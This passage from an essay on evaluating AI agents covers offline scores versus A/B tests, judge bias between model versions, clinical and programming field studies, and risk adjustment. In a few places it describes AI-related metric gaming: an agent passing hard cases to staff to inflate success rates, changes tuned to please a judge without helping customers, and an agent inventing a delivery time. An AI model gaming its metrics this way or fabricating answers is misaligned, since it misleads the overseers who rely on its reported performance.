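$$0.6 \times \frac{4}{4+1} \times \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09} = 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.24$$

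A team that found an $R^2$ of 0.24 might abandon a good test score. Schultzberg corrects for measurement noise by subtracting its known variances before calculating $R^2$. In simulations with 200 past changes, this removed most of the bias, but individual estimates were still imprecise. When the true $R^2$ was 0.5 and there was as much noise as signal, they were typically off by about 0.17.

The correction recovers the relationship between the true effects, but the score of the next change will be noisy too, so the rule has to allow for that as well. In the example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. For a new change with a measured gain of $x$ points, the expected effect on the outcome is

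$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

with a standard deviation of 0.216. A gain of 2 points gives an expected improvement of 0.19 and a 19% chance of no improvement at all, so the change goes to an A/B test. The risk falls to 10% at a gain of 2.94 points, which is the threshold for shipping. The threshold for dropping a change is a loss of 3.02 points.

Only 14% of changes clear the shipping threshold. The company drops another 6% and still has to test the remaining 80%. A stronger relationship helps, but less than one might hope:

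| True $R^2$ | Gain needed to ship | Shipped untested | Dropped | A/B tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | under 1% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

So even with a score that explains 90% of the variation in outcomes, the company would A/B test more than half of its changes. Many changes have effects so close to zero that even a very good score can't reliably show whether they improve or worsen the outcome. Running the offline test on more tasks also lowers the threshold, because it reduces the measurement error in the score. Halving that error lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, and doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

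The 10% limit applies to a change that only just clears the threshold. Most shipped changes clear it by more, so on average about 5% of shipped changes fail to help. A team can lose this margin if it adjusts each change only until the score passes, because its releases will then cluster near the threshold, where the risk is highest.

### Which past changes count

These figures assume the company knows the true relationship, but in practice the company has to estimate it. Schultzberg simulated rules with a 5% limit. A log of 100 past changes with comparable A/B tests is already large for one product team, but with a log that size, 20% of the estimated rules exceeded the limit, and in the worst simulated case 17% of the shipped changes failed to help. With 400 past changes, 6% of the rules exceeded the limit.

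If a team combines different kinds of changes to fill out its log, the score can appear to predict the outcome better than it does. When one kind tends to do badly on both the score and the outcome, and another tends to do well on both, the combined data will show a strong correlation even if the score predicts nothing within either kind. Schultzberg gives a case where $R^2$ is 0 in both groups and 0.81 in the combined data.

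In a more realistic simulation, the test score predicted the real outcome with an $R^2$ of 0.72 for prompt edits, 0.02 for model swaps, and 0.27 for both combined. A rule based on both kinds of change shipped about a tenth of the model swaps, and 10.6% of those shipped failed to help, above the promised limit of 5%. A rule based on model swaps alone would have sent all of them to an A/B test. Fleming called this problem "bridging" in drug trials.

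Sorting the log by type doesn't help if the team can't see the relevant difference. When one change in five followed a weaker relationship without the team knowing, a rule with a 10% limit was wrong on 26% of the changes it shipped. The company should also calculate the score and the outcome from different conversations. Otherwise, an unusually easy week of customers would raise both and make the score look more predictive than it is. In one simulation with strongly correlated errors, an $R^2$ of 0.6 appeared as 0.98.

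### Judges and new versions

Noise averages out over enough tasks, but a judge that treats two versions differently causes an error that doesn't. In another of Schultzberg's examples, the judge recognises 90% of good replies and wrongly accepts 5% of bad ones. The new version is better, with 65% good replies against 63%. But it writes in a slightly different style, and the judge recognises only 87% of its good replies. The pass rates, in percent, are

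$$\text{old: } 0.90 \times 63 + 0.05 \times 37 = 58.55$$

$$\text{new: } 0.87 \times 65 + 0.05 \times 35 = 58.30$$

A true gain of 2 points now appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more replies would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. If the judge had recognised 90% of the good replies from each version, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points. This shrinkage does little harm, because the measured effects of past changes in the log shrink in the same way.

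*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) measured how common the problem is among coding agents. The study covered 35 agents built on one simple harness and 250 tasks, each of which required fixing a real software fault. The software's own tests determined whether a fix worked, and three language models judged the same fixes without seeing the test results. Before collecting the judgements, Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions. Each judge compared every pair, giving 60 comparisons.

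In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the old and new versions. A simulated judge whose accuracy depended only on the task would have produced such a result about 1% of the time. The judges were much too lenient. For a typical agent, two accepted about 66% of failed fixes and the third accepted 40%. They were also more lenient with better agents, accepting failed fixes from the stronger half 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half on the same tasks. As a result, they overstated the new version's advantage by 2.8 points on average.

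The judges apparently found the better agents' failed fixes more convincing, and the reason seems to be the code itself. The judges saw no closing message from the agent, and when Li added one in a randomized experiment, they did not accept more failed fixes on average. Some of the apparent leniency may be due to faulty tests. A separate model that could see the maintainers' own solution disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed fixes that most of the judges had accepted. But these disputes were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones, so they don't explain why the better agents' failures were more convincing.

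Li then compared the decisions a company would have made using the judges' scores with those it would have made using the tests, counting a new version as better only if a 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The decisions differed in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, only the judge's scores showed an improvement, and in three, only the test results did. In one pair, the new version's solve rate was 0.4 points lower, yet two judges scored it 8 and 10 points higher.

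Two findings make these disagreements less serious. In six of the eight unconfirmed improvements, the test results also leaned towards the new version, and no judge confidently preferred a version that the tests had shown to be worse. The simulated judge with no bias between versions disagreed with the tests even more often, in about 33% of comparisons, probably because its errors shrank real differences until they were too small to detect. The real judges' bias happened to favour the stronger agents, which offset some of this shrinkage.

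A judge's bias can also favor the agent that completes fewer tasks. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet when graded by the state of the database, but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The policy tells agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, about seven times in a typical successful one, while GPT-4o broke it much less. GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when it failed Claude. Whether this was a judge error is debatable, because the judge was instructed to check whether the agent had followed the policy. But a company that wanted its tasks done correctly would have chosen the worse agent if it had relied on the judge.

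### Correcting the judge

A company can make its comparison of two versions less accurate if it corrects the new version's score using the judge's error rates on the old version, where it already has reliable labels. In Li's coding tests, this correction raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse.

The correction divides by $J$, the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad work. If the judge's treatment of the new version has shifted its score by $\delta$, the error after the correction is

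$$\frac{\delta}{J}$$

For these judges, $J$ was typically between 0.2 and 0.4. With a $J$ of 0.3, a shift of 3 points becomes an error of 10 points. The same shift would cause a smaller error with a judge that better separates good work from bad, but a company with such a judge would also have less to correct.

It is safer to check a random sample of tasks from both versions against the real standard, such as a test suite or a careful human reviewer. With 80 tasks, Li's 95% confidence intervals for the difference between versions were 14.9 points wide. Combining those results with the judge's verdicts on all the tasks narrowed them to 14.2 points, so using the judge saved almost no labelling. Half of the version pairs differed by less than 5 points, and 80 tasks are usually too few to detect a difference that small, with or without a judge. A company can run the tests on every SWE-bench task.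 For customer service, where each label takes a person's time, it may be unable to measure small improvements this way.

### Headlines and bank cards

Little published data shows how well test scores predict real outcomes across many changes. Schultzberg used an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy, each of which randomly assigned readers to different headlines for the same article. Excluding faulty and small tests left 183. The test score was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the real outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

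The score explained 2.3% of the variation in the effects on clicks, after correction for noise. Measurement error was fairly small in both the score and the click effects, so it can't account for the low figure. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline would have gone to an A/B test, which is the right outcome when a score predicts so little.

The result is little evidence of how well a better-chosen score would predict outcomes. The judge rated clarity, but a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. Schultzberg chose the archive to show that a precise score can still be a poor predictor, and the result does show that. The changes were also all to headlines, and the result might be quite different for prompt edits to a support agent.

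At the digital bank Nubank, test scores matched what customers wanted much more closely. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers customers asking where their new card is. The team built judges for five kinds of failure, such as not checking the delivery data or leaving the problem unresolved. They tested ten versions of the agent with real customers and compared each with a baseline that could only look up articles and transfer the customer to staff. The outcome was a net promoter score collected right after the conversation, based on how likely customers say they are to recommend the bank.

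Versions that failed the offline tests less often had more satisfied customers. The two best versions cut the average failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised the satisfaction score by up to 37 points. Another version barely improved on either measure. The share of customers served without a human also rose by 29 points, which suggests that satisfaction did not rise just because the agent passed more hard cases to staff.

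The judges that produced these scores were only moderately accurate. They agreed with the bank's analysts on 73% to 89% of examples for the four kinds of failure with reported results. Evidently a judge's scores can still track satisfaction when it misgrades quite a few replies, as long as its mistakes don't favour one version.

Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but do not give a coefficient, and ten versions are too few to estimate one precisely. If they had found a correlation of 0.8 across ten independent changes, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95, so the score could explain anywhere from 12% to 90% of the variation in satisfaction. In Schultzberg's example, that is roughly the difference between testing nearly everything and testing about half.

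The ten versions were also not independent. Each built on earlier ones, and the agent gained tools for tracking deliveries and issuing replacement cards. All but a very poor score would distinguish an agent that can replace a lost card from one that can't. The next decision will probably concern a much smaller change to an agent that already works, and the comparison with the baseline provides little evidence about how well the score works for changes that small. The team also used the scores to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of them. Schultzberg found that filtering a log this way can raise the corrected $R^2$ to 1 when the true value is 0.6.

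Nubank's other agents suggest that the relationship doesn't carry over between agents. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debts, the failure rate fell by 3.5 points and satisfaction rose by 40. For an agent that explains credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points and satisfaction rose by 4.5. Each agent had its own tests, so the points aren't directly comparable. Still, a prediction based on the card agent's record would have greatly overestimated the credit-limit agent's gain in satisfaction.

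The Nubank results are good evidence that a team can use well-chosen tests to find large improvements to one agent, but they don't show that the team could have skipped the A/B tests.

### Auditing what the score has approved

Once a company starts shipping changes based on the score alone, it stops collecting the evidence that justified relying on the score. In Schultzberg's example, the company runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large gains in the score stopped helping customers, the A/B tests might show almost nothing unusual, because changes with large gains are no longer A/B tested.

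This could happen as the team learns which replies the judge scores highly. For instance, the team might find that the judge gives higher scores to replies that restate the customer's problem, and then make a series of changes that each raise the score by 4 points without solving any customer's problem.

Schultzberg simulated a break in the link between test scores and customer benefit. In each period, the team proposed 150 changes and shipped about 19 of them without an A/B test. From the seventh period on, improvements in true test performance beyond 2 points brought customers no further benefit and began to reduce it slightly. The share of shipped changes that failed to help rose to 31%, or about six changes per period, which was three times the promised limit. A statistical alarm on the remaining A/B tests was practically useless. It detected the break in only 1.7% of the simulations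 and raised a false alarm before the break in 4.7%.

The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the approved changes anyway. The sample has to be random because a team that audited only the changes it doubted would learn little about the rest. When the simulated company audited 40% of the changes it would have shipped untested, the same kind of alarm detected the break in 96% of the simulations, typically after three or four periods. The company then went back to testing every change. It shipped about 23 harmful or useless changes after the break, compared with 59 without audits.

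Audits on this scale are practical because, for every 100 changes, they add back only five or six of the about 20 A/B tests that the rule saves. An audit doesn't have to delay the release, because most customers can have the new version at once while a small random group keeps the old one.

However, few companies propose 150 comparable changes in a period. An airline that made 30 changes a year would ship about four on the score alone. A 40% audit would cover only one or two of those, so the airline could take years to notice that the score had stopped predicting the real outcome. It might as well audit all four, much as the FDA requires a confirmatory trial for every drug it approves on a weak surrogate.

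## Systems that include people

A higher test score may not help customers, because people do part of the work. A traveller has to tell the airline's agent what went wrong, understand the reply and act on it, and a member of staff may have to approve the refund. People leave out facts, misread answers, accept bad advice and ignore good advice. They also change how they work once they have a new tool. Testing the model alone reveals little of this, and much of the research tests agents without real users. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert reviews, and researchers examined the effects on clinical work less consistently.

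### Patients who ask a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the medical information in a chatbot's model fails to reach its users. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems written by doctors. Participants had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally turn to.

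| | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model named one when given the full description | 95% on average |
| The model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant named one afterwards | at most 34.5% |
| Participants in the control group named one | 47% |

People named a relevant condition less often with the chatbots than without them, although the models alone could nearly always name one. The models alone were right about what to do next only 56% of the time, and participants using them were right at most 44% of the time, about the same as the control group.

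The table shows two separate losses. Some relevant conditions never came up, partly because participants left out facts. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

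Other conditions came up in the conversation but not in the participant's answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of them were relevant. Of the conditions participants then named, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were acting out a description, and someone with a real headache might report it differently. But neither limitation is a reason for a hospital to assume its patients will get the 95%.

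Testing with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated patients, to test ten models on 1,200 scenarios in which an agent could book appointments and manage prescriptions. Triage, the judgement of how urgent a problem is, was acceptable in 32% of conversations for the weakest models and 88% for the strongest. Agents often booked what the patient asked for without checking the symptoms first. These results are useful for choosing a model, but the 88% is weak evidence of how real patients would fare.

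Simulated patients are more informative when they copy a known human habit. *SIM-UT* (2026) had them play down their symptoms, with remarks such as "it's basically stopped". In response, triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma all tended to lower their urgency estimates. Adding rules to the prompt did not fully solve the problem, because some of the failures came from the software that routed the conversation. According to the paper, satisfaction ratings would miss these failures, since people who have just played down a symptom are likely to welcome a reassuring reply.

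### Two kinds of help for radiologists

Professionals can also do worse with software than its test results suggest. Computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, reached American clinics after the FDA approved it in 1998. The evidence for it came mainly from reader studies, in which researchers re-examine a set of old mammograms that includes many known cancers. By 2008, clinics used CAD for about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

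*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin et al., 2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had started using computer-aided detection. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. The cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

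A larger study covered later years, when radiologists had had more time to get used to the software, but its results were no more encouraging. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 625,625 digital mammograms read with or without CAD. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, and those who worked both ways missed more cancers when they used CAD. Neither study randomly assigned the software, so differences between patients may have affected the results.

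The mix of cases in a reader study helps explain the disappointment. Suppose CAD puts two false marks on each examination. If half of the examinations in a reader study show cancer, the radiologist sees four false marks for every cancer. In ordinary screening, where perhaps five women in 1,000 have cancer, the radiologist sees 400 false marks for every cancer. Some radiologists may learn to dismiss the marks, including the correct ones, and others may look less carefully at areas without a mark.

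The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer AI inside a working screening programme. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software trained on mammograms gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk ones. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

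Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* that there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure.

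Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be tumours that the next routine screening would have caught, in which case the women got treatment earlier. Some may be tumours that would never have caused harm. The next round of screening should help to distinguish between these explanations. The trial has not shown whether using AI in screening reduces deaths.

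MASAI's software was better than the old CAD, but its workflow was also different, so nobody can tell from these studies how much each contributed. CAD added marks to the images for the same radiologist to review, and most American mammograms had only one reader to begin with. MASAI instead used the risk score to decide which women needed a second reader. A clinic that bought the MASAI software and used it to put marks on every image would be using a system that the trial didn't test.

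### Alerts that clinicians ignore

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work during patient visits. The tool reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who can then change the decision or acknowledge the alert and carry on.

In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to an AI decision support tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors read a sample of the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, funded the study.

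At first the alerts had little effect. Clinicians with the tool left 35 to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, about the same as the control group, where the software ran without showing its alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while in the control group it stayed at about 40%. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and by 13% afterwards. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so testing the model alone could not have predicted this improvement.

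Clinicians also changed their work before any alert appeared. The share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they were learning from the tool. Their visits and notes were longer, with a median visit of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

Longer notes make the result harder to interpret, because the doctors who counted the errors saw only the notes. A clinician who starts writing down what they always did will appear to make fewer mistakes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested for this at two clinics in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined the same patient and later judged both versions without knowing which was which.

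The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback was helpful. University doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that the feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. It did not help them detect more of these conditions.

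The model made almost four recommendations per patient. Those about tests and prescriptions were as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

If 50 of 100 recommendations are helpful and 50 are harmful to the same degree, a health worker who follows a third of each gets no net benefit. One who follows half of the helpful recommendations and a sixth of the harmful ones also follows about 33 in total, but follows about 17 more helpful ones than harmful ones. Human review of a model's advice therefore adds safety only if the reviewer can tell which advice is wrong, and the reviewers in this study mostly couldn't.

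Missing information was part of the problem, as it was for Bean and colleagues' participants. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved but still closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

### From better notes to healthier patients

Penda's first study did not clearly show whether patients benefited. When staff called patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. What patients do after a visit can also be a misleading measure. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

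*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda that used patients' health as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

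Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The notes were again clearly better with the tool. The odds that experts considered the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher.

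Two explanations are plausible, and both may be partly right. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool has few failures to prevent. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more failure per 1,000 patients. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. The tool may also have improved the notes more than the care. For example, the trial found no significant difference in whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotics.

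Clinicians also made limited use of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified only 28% of the time. Unlike in the earlier study, the researchers added no incentives to use the tool, so the result is closer to what a clinic would get by introducing the tool alone. Together, the two studies suggest that Penda's coaching is worth testing as a separate part of the system.

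### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

In 2025, the research organisation METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They had the programmers list 246 real tasks, then randomly chose which ones the programmers could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

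The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The programmers already knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add, and the models lacked much of the unwritten knowledge that the work required.

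This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

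Both figures probably understate the benefit, because programmers' growing reliance on AI interfered with the experiment. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some programmers ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

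Asking people is easier than running such an experiment, but the results depend on the question and on who answers it. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about the value of their work gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. People may use the time they save on tasks that would not have been worth doing before, such as making an attractive dashboard that a research project doesn't need. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group. An airline whose staff say the agent saves them hours should therefore also check how many customers they help in a day.

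### What one careful deployment monitors

Hyperscribe, an agent made by Canvas Medical, turns audio of a medical consultation into entries in the patient's record, such as diagnoses and prescriptions. It works inside Canvas's record system, which medical practices use. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company monitors it. Canvas funded the study, and several of the researchers work for the company.

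They track scores on a test set, feedback from clinicians, technical performance and cost. For the test set, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking marking criteria for 823 cases, most from real consultations. Before the company releases a new version, a language model scores that version's notes against these criteria. Over seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all the gain came when the company switched to newer models. Three earlier rounds of changes to prompts and software had made almost no difference.

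Users reported problems that the test set could not reveal. Clinicians complained, for example, that they couldn't stop a recording while it was paused, and the company redesigned the controls. One clinician reported that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The company traced the mistake to the step that turns the transcript into instructions, rewrote the prompt and switched to speech recognition that was better at telling speakers apart. Between September and December 2025, the share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%.

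This monitoring is more thorough than most published monitoring, but Shah and colleagues do not report whether patients received the right drugs or were harmed by a wrong entry. They also do not measure how often clinicians notice the agent's mistakes before the entries become part of the record.

The fall in error reports is encouraging but ambiguous. It is based on 107 comments from early users, and clinicians can report only the errors they notice. If they came to trust the agent and read its entries less carefully, error reports would fall even if the agent made as many mistakes as before. An average score can also hide serious faults. One of the problems the paper lists as under investigation is the mixing of data between patients, the cause of which is still unclear.

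The company could measure clinicians' attention directly by placing known mistakes in practice records and counting how many they correct. To check how patients are affected, it could have someone compare a random sample of prescriptions with the recorded consultations and call the patients a week later, as Penda does.

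## Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose one of those calls reached a patient who had received the wrong drug. The error is a failure of the whole system, but the company has to repair a particular part. The speech recognition may have transcribed the drug's name incorrectly, the model may have entered it wrongly, or the clinician may have signed the entry without reading it. Assigning blame and comparing agents also require knowing the cause. A hospital shouldn't be blamed for deaths that no hospital could have prevented, and an agent isn't better than another just because it gets easier requests.

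### Observed and expected deaths

A hospital's death rate depends partly on its case mix, meaning how ill its patients are when they arrive. Risk adjustment tries to allow for this. A statistical model estimates each patient's risk of dying, $p_i$, from facts such as age and diagnosis. The sum of these risks is the expected number of deaths, and analysts compare it with the number observed:

$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{\text{observed deaths}}{\sum_i p_i}$$

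Take two hospitals with 1,000 patients each:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients (1% expected to die) | 900 | 500 |
| High-risk patients (10% expected to die) | 100 | 500 |
| Expected deaths | 19 | 55 |
| Observed deaths | 24 | 44 |
| Observed / expected | 1.26 | 0.80 |

Hospital B's death rate is 4.4%, compared with 2.4% at hospital A, but hospital B had fewer deaths than expected and hospital A had more.

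The ratio is a fair measure of care only if nothing else explains the difference that remains after adjustment. *Comparison of three different methods for risk adjustment in neonatal medicine* (Adams, Braun and colleagues, 2017) calls this attributional validity, and distinguishes it from predictive validity, which is how well the model predicts who dies. The study covered very premature babies in nine Swiss intensive care units. Its models predicted deaths very well, and the units' patients differed in risk, with expected death rates from 11.2% to 15.9%. Yet adjustment hardly changed the comparison between units. Across seven outcomes, changing the method, or not adjusting at all, moved a unit from one side of "as expected" to the other in only 14 of 252 cases. The researchers could not measure how much of the remaining difference was due to care.

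The model also left out anything the units themselves did. Counting a complication caused by a unit's own staff would have raised that baby's expected risk and given the unit credit for a difficult case.

In the BMJ in 2010, Lilford and Pronovost called judging hospitals by their death rates "a bad idea that just won't go away". Most people who die in hospital would have died even with good care, so a hospital can suffer lasting stigma for a poor ratio of actual to expected deaths that its care did not cause. Mohammed and colleagues warned in 2009 that adjusting for how sick patients are can make a comparison less fair. If one hospital records its patients' other illnesses more thoroughly than another, its patients look sicker on paper, so its expected deaths rise and its ratio improves.

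Girling and colleagues estimated the size of the problem in a 2012 modelling study. If 6% of hospital deaths are preventable, at most 9% of the hospitals in the worst 2.5% by adjusted ratio are also in the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. If 15% are preventable, the figure could reach 30%. Picking hospitals at random would be right 2.5% of the time, so the ratio contains some information, but in both cases most of the hospitals it flags are not among the worst for preventable deaths.

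Individual doctors are even harder to judge. Pham, Schrag and colleagues found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that a typical Medicare patient saw two primary care doctors and five specialists in a year, across four practices. The doctor a payment scheme would assign the patient to typically accounted for only 35% of the visits.

A surgeon can also improve a published death rate by refusing risky patients. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) found that bypass patients in those states then became healthier before surgery, relative to patients elsewhere, and that sicker heart patients had worse outcomes.

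Peterson and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about New York in 1998. Deaths after bypass surgery among older patients fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. Older heart-attack patients also became more likely to get the operation, which is hard to reconcile with surgeons turning them away. One difference between the studies is that Peterson's death rates covered only people who had surgery, while Dranove's team also followed heart-attack patients who didn't. Only the second approach can detect harm to patients whom surgeons refused.

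Defenders of outcome reporting add that patients care about survival, and that no list of recommended steps covers everything a surgical team does. Adams and colleagues suggest that small groups of clinics compare their adjusted and unadjusted results and discuss what might explain the differences. This more modest use of the figures avoids treating the ratio as a final judgment.

### Passing the hard cases to staff

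An airline's agent can raise its success rate without getting better at its job by handing hard requests to staff. Suppose it receives 700 easy requests and 300 hard ones, and resolves 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for 78% overall. A new version is no better at either kind, but it passes 200 of the hard requests to staff and resolves 680 of the 800 it keeps, or 85%. At the old version's success rates for each kind, the airline should expect 680 successes on those 800 requests. The ratio of observed to expected successes is therefore 1, which indicates no improvement.

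Gupta and colleagues describe a trade-off between automation and customer satisfaction at Nubank. A company can usually raise its satisfaction scores by automating less, for example by transferring frustrated customers straight to staff. Nubank measures satisfaction with its agent and with its staff separately, so a transfer can remove a likely bad rating from the agent's average.

Handing over a hard case may still be the right decision. To find out, the airline has to follow all 1,000 requests, including those that staff finished. It also has to judge difficulty from what it knew before the agent replied. Conversation length would be a poor measure of difficulty, because a bad agent can turn an easy request into a long exchange and then get credit for handling a hard one.

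### Model gaps and missing business data

Some failures happen because nobody gave the agent the information it needed. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates agents that answer customers on behalf of many businesses. A customer might ask whether a shop can deliver within three days. If the shop's records contain the answer and the agent gets it wrong, the operator has to fix the agent. But if the shop never supplied its delivery times, the operator can only ask for them.

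Luo and Gao distinguish model-capability gaps from knowledge-coverage gaps. Their system places each conversation in one of seven end states: fully resolved, partly resolved, invalid but handled well, unfinished but handled well, model gap, knowledge gap, or both gaps. The company reports two rates, the share of conversations without a model gap and the share without a knowledge gap.

If 12 of 100 conversations have only a model gap, 8 have only a knowledge gap and 5 have both, then 83% have no model gap and 87% have no knowledge gap. Adding the failures behind these two rates gives 30 instead of 25, because the five conversations with both gaps are counted twice. In one of those five, the agent might have invented a delivery time that the shop had not supplied. The shop could have prevented this by supplying the time, or a more careful model could have by replying that it had no delivery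 time. Sorting failures by owner works well when only one gap is present, but when both are, someone has to decide how to divide the responsibility.

### Reading the record of a failed run

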